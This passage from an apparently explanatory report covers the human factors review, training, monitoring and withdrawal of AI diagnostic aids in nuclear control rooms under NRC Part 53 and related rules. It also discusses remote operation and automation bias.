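5. **Assembling the plan.** The reviewer sets out the documents to read, the tests to attend, the staff needed and the dates.

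The applicant can reduce the scope of the plan, but for an operating licence it must still cover function allocation, staffing and the important human actions, unless the underlying rules don't apply. If the applicant says that no human action is important, the reviewer checks the method used to reach that conclusion. Exemption requests are also always in scope.

This flexibility should direct effort to the right places, but it makes the result depend more on the reviewer. A reviewer who regards the aid as a convenience might not target it. An applicant who wants a predictable review should therefore explain early and plainly which decisions the aid could influence.

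### Two types of plant

Part 53 divides plants into two classes. A self-reliant-mitigation facility has to meet five conditions, set out in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, the online text of the federal rule:

- The plant meets its safety criteria without credited human action to limit an accident.
- The risk analysis shows the same for the events it covers.
- The function allocation gives no credited safety function to people.
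- The safety features don't need manual operation when equipment fails, and credible human errors can't disable them.
- The plant doesn't need important human actions as an extra layer of defence.

All other plants are interaction-dependent-mitigation facilities. A plant whose crew has to find and isolate a ruptured steam generator would be one if its owner applied under Part 53.

| | Self-reliant | Interaction-dependent |
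|---|---|---|
| Who runs the reactor | Generally licensed reactor operators | Specifically licensed operators and senior operators |
| What the staff must do for safety | Keep the plant within its licence conditions, declare emergencies, notify the NRC, oversee maintenance | The same kinds of duties, plus any actions that the safety analysis credits |
| Likely human factors review | May be limited to the five conditions and the operators' remaining duties | Examines the credited actions and the displays, staffing and tests that support them |

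The lighter review is reasonable if the plant meets the conditions, but it could overlook an AI aid. Operators of a self-reliant plant still decide whether safety equipment is fit for service, and an aid might wrongly indicate that a passive cooling system is ready or recommend closing a valve that the system needs open. The fourth condition gives the reviewer a reason to ask whether an operator who followed wrong advice could disable a safety feature. If so, the plant doesn't belong in the self-reliant class, even though its safety analysis credits no operator action.

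### Where guidance for AI is missing

The Southwest Research Institute looked for gaps in the NRC's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the agency's rules. It asked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether a reviewer could use the guide to evaluate it. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight groups. The largest group concerns periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where the guides are written for work done by people.

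The group on training and human factors leaves open whether operators should train only on the controls that people still operate, and whether AI systems need a switch that hands control back. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice counts against limiting training in this way, and a handover switch is useful only to operators who have practised taking over.

The NRC examined more than 500 guides for the assessment, which it published in October 2024. Its summary is more reassuring, calling the current framework "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas that need clarification. (The NRC's *Super Intelligence* page explains that the agency's web pages now use that term for AI, following an executive order of 29 September 2026.) The two accounts are compatible. Most US requirements specify that an action must be completed, not who completes it, which leaves room for an AI aid but doesn't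 help a reviewer decide how much wrong advice a crew may accept.

Adaptive automation shifts work between operator and machine. The NRC considers its guidance adequate for reviewing how operators monitor such a system, how they detect its failure and how the applicant tests it, but inadequate for reviewing how the automation is arranged and what conditions trigger a shift, which a designer has to settle first. This finding concerns the third revision of NUREG-0700. Morrow and Hughes Green don't mention new criteria for triggers in their account of the fourth.

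Until such criteria exist, applicants have to propose and defend their own. Agreeing on them with the NRC before running crew trials would help, because recruiting 40 crews a second time would be impractical.

### Rules outside the United States

The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in September 2024. Its guiding principles are more useful for planning a safety argument than for deciding whether a particular aid is acceptable. A newer US project with France and Germany is more practical, but it concerns the regulators' own use of language software, for example to classify event reports.

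The IAEA's 2019 safety guide on human factors engineering in plant design, SSG-51, makes recommendations that member states can adopt. It covers mostly the same topics as NUREG-0711, from analysis and design to testing and monitoring in service. It predates today's language models, so designers have to work out how to apply it to them.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias. This is a good list for a control room aid, but only a crew trial can show whether operators who are aware of the bias still accept wrong advice.

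It is less clear whether the Act covers AI in a nuclear control room. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't name nuclear plants, but it includes AI used as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. An AI controller that protects a power reactor would probably qualify. A diagnostic aid might too, because its failure could endanger people, but a developer could argue that the aid only informs the crew and that conventional systems provide the protection. AI in a research reactor that generates no electricity would fall outside this category.

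Nobody has yet had to test these readings. The EU has postponed the duties for uses on that list to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into already regulated products to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). A European plant planning an aid now should still design it for Article 14, since the aid will probably be in use after those dates.

### Remote operation

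Some developers want to run reactors from centres far from the site. Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation*, define remote operation as command and control of the reactor from outside the site boundary. They describe three arrangements:

- Operators run the plant from a control room on site, while an outside centre watches the data.
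- An outside centre runs the plant, and operators on site can take over in a complete local control room.
- An outside centre runs the plant, and the site has at most a small panel, for example to shut the reactor down.

Only the last two count as remote operation. But if staff at a monitoring centre recommend actions and the operators on site routinely carry them out, the centre is partly running the plant.

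The designers' case is largely economic. *Proposed Operation Levels for Remotely Operated Nuclear Reactors* argues that stationing highly trained staff at isolated sites costs too much for advanced reactors. A company could instead put its control centre where workers live and the reactor where people need heat and power. Paese, in *Human Factors Engineering in Advanced Plants*, also cites a lower risk of human error and faster fault detection. The cost argument is convincing for a small reactor in a remote community. The claim about human error needs evidence, and Paese also lists situation awareness among the challenges.

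Remote operators who rarely intervene could fall out of the loop, and would also lose cues that on-site operators use without thinking. The NRC's examples are the sounds of a turbine trip and of a relief valve opening. These cues can reveal a faulty instrument when what the operator hears doesn't match what the screen shows. Video and extra sensors can replace some of these cues, but their signals also travel over the link that may fail.

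Supervising several units adds the risk of acting on the wrong one. In studies, people controlling several drones sometimes concentrated on one and neglected the others, or missed important changes. Refineries bring in more staff during busy periods, which is harder for a nuclear plant if nobody with the right licence is nearby.

Central control could also give operators more experience with real events. Suppose each unit needs a significant intervention once every two years and five crews share the work. Each crew would handle an event about once every ten years with one unit, and about once every 20 months with six. The advantage disappears if one storm or network fault disturbs all six units at once, so a staffing test should include that case.

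Lost communication is the most distinctive problem of remote operation. If the data link freezes, the displayed level in steam generator B may stay steady while the real level rises, and an AI aid that reads the same data could report no fault. The screen should show the age of every reading, and the aid should stop giving diagnoses when its data are too old. *Digital Twin Verification for Advanced Reactor Remote Operations* (2023) proposes a simulation that helps operators judge whether incoming data are valid and whether the reactor can carry out their commands. The simulation would need to be independent of the aid, or both could make the same mistake.

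Handing control from the centre to the site is another weak point. Hughes Green and colleagues want reliable ways to establish who has control, and they warn that small differences in colours or terms between the two control rooms could mislead the people taking over. Shipping is a precedent for caution, since remote piloting was typical in open water but local crews did most of the work in busy waters near shore.

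The United States has no experience of running a commercial reactor remotely. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the nearest precedent is a system that sends live plant data to the NRC in an emergency but gives the agency no control. Part 53 allows a plant to follow outside signals about electricity demand if an automatic system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse an unsafe request. Other forms of remote operation would probably need exemptions. When Hughes Green and colleagues wrote, NRC staff were still considering whether a safety analysis could rely on remote actions. The agency has since issued RIL 2026-01, a research letter dated 13 April 2026 that recommends guidance on remote operation.

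### Smaller crews

Plants licensed under the older rules need an exemption to go below the minimum crew. Under Part 53, an applicant can propose its own crew size in a staffing plan, but must support it with analysis, simulator tests or models of human performance. Kuula, Heikkilä and Wahlström (2026), in *Operational Challenges in Small Modular Reactors*, include smaller crews, remote staff and central management of several plants among the challenges these reactors pose.

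Small, simple reactors can justify smaller crews because they respond slowly and need fewer operator actions. An AI aid that does the diagnosis is a much weaker reason to cut staff, because the person removed could have noticed when the diagnosis was wrong. The staffing test should therefore include a wrong diagnosis, a complete failure of the aid and a second problem elsewhere in the plant.

The proposed version of Part 53 introduced an alternative to the shift technical advisor, in which an engineer advises crews remotely, possibly at several plants at once. That engineer might check the aid's answer as well as an advisor in the building, but only if she isn't busy with another plant. If she sees only the aid's display, her agreement adds little assurance that the answer is right.

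### Training with and without the aid

Federal rules call for a "systems approach to training", which eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines in five parts. The plant analyses the job, derives learning objectives, designs the training to meet them, tests the trainees, and revises the training based on how they perform at work. For the tube rupture aid, an objective could be "identify the broken steam generator within the time available when the aid names the wrong one". "Understand the aid's limitations" would be a poor objective, because an operator could recite the limitations and still follow bad advice.

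Crews need three kinds of practice:

- **Without the aid.** The crew diagnoses the accident from the instruments and procedures alone. Some runs should start with the aid off, and in others it should fail partway through, when the crew has already begun to rely on it.
- **With the aid wrong.** The wrong answer should be plausible and should come without warning. Cases in which the aid shows no fault matter just as much.
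- **With the aid right.** Crews also have to learn when to accept good advice promptly, or they may waste the time it could save.

It is difficult to decide how often the aid should be wrong in training. If an aid that is wrong 5% of the time fails at the same rate in training, it would be wrong in only one of 20 scenarios, which gives the crew almost no practice at catching its mistakes. If it is wrong in half of them, the crew may learn to distrust it. Instructors can include more failures than the plant would see, provided they tell crews so and show them the aid's measured record. The debriefing should concentrate on which reading would have exposed the mistake. It should also cover cases in which the crew accepted correct advice without checking, since the same habit would lead them to accept wrong advice.

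To find out whether crews are keeping their skills, the plant needs a measurement of how they performed before the aid was introduced. Suppose crews took an average of six minutes to identify the broken steam generator, with ten minutes available. The plant could repeat the test without the aid every six months and set a limit of eight minutes. If the average rose to nine minutes, crews would have only one minute to spare without the aid, even if they took only three minutes with it. An average can hide one weak crew, so the plant also needs a record for each crew.

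Operators who join after the aid is introduced have no earlier skill in unaided diagnosis to retain, so it would be sensible to qualify them on it before they use the aid. Licence examinations should likewise include some scenarios without the aid. The NRC is still developing its position on this, and its *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026) lists new examination standards among the matters the agency expects to consider.

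It also lists training that the reactor's vendor provides. A vendor knows the aid best but has a commercial reason to choose scenarios that the aid handles well. The plant should choose the failure scenarios itself, using its own event records.

### Watching the aid in use

Crew performance and the plant both change after approval. The simplest number to collect is the override rate, the share of advice that crews reject, but it is easy to misread. Suppose the aid gives 200 pieces of advice a year and ten are wrong:

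| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected | 4 of 190 | 9 of 190 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |

The override rate hasn't moved, but crews now accept 70% of the wrong advice instead of 20%. In the earlier error model, the aid did more harm than good once crews accepted more than roughly 29% to 35% of its wrong advice. Ten wrong answers a year are too few to prove that crews have changed, but enough to justify a simulator test. These figures require an engineer to establish afterwards whether each piece of advice was correct, for instance from what maintenance staff found.

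Counting errors is also a slow way to notice that the aid itself has deteriorated. Suppose its normal error rate is 5%, it gives 100 pieces of advice a year, and the plant investigates if ten or more are wrong. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the plant would have only about a 55% chance of detecting the change in the first year. Ten plants with the same version could pool their 1,000 pieces of advice a year and investigate at 65 errors, which would almost certainly reveal the change. Most of these cases would be smaller faults because tube ruptures are so rare, and the plants would still need simulator tests for ruptures.

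The plant can monitor the causes of errors as well as the errors themselves. One cause is drift, a gradual move away from the conditions in the training data. Staff plug worn steam generator tubes, load different fuel and replace pumps, and each change alters normal readings. A monthly comparison of current readings with the training data can reveal drift before the aid gives a wrong answer. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the analysis of regulatory gaps called for AI systems to actively identify unfamiliar inputs and anomalous outputs, and to stop errors from spreading.

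A changed sensor can cause the same trouble immediately. If a new radiation monitor reports in different units, the aid might treat a high reading as normal. Every work order for an instrument that feeds the aid should require an engineer to test the aid before it returns to service. After a software update, the plant should tell crews what has changed and keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

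Staff should file a condition report whenever the aid is wrong or misses a fault, even if the crew catches the mistake. A mistake the crew catches probably won't meet the thresholds for a report to the NRC, so it could otherwise go unrecorded. Other plants with the same aid need to see these reports quickly because they may soon face the same fault.

### When to switch it off

The plant should agree on the grounds for withdrawal before the aid goes into service, when nobody has yet come to depend on it. Reasonable grounds would include:

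- The aid gives a confident wrong diagnosis in conditions that the tests covered, and engineers can't explain it.
- Someone has changed the software or a sensor without the required test.
- The aid presents old or missing data as current.
- In simulator tests, crews accept more wrong advice than the approval criteria allowed.
- False alarms have become so frequent that operators dismiss them without looking.

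The shift manager should be able to switch the aid off at once, without proving that it is faulty. Switching it back on should require an explanation of the fault and a new test. A partial withdrawal may be enough. If the aid fails only during start-up, the plant can block it then. If crews follow its recommendations too readily, the plant can return it to displaying the readings without naming a steam generator.

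A decline in unaided skill needs different treatment, because switching off the aid would force crews to rely on skills that have weakened. The plant should retrain them first, with extra staff on shift if necessary. A plant that has cut its crew because of the aid also can't safely switch it off until it finds more operators, so managers may be tempted to keep using an aid they no longer trust.
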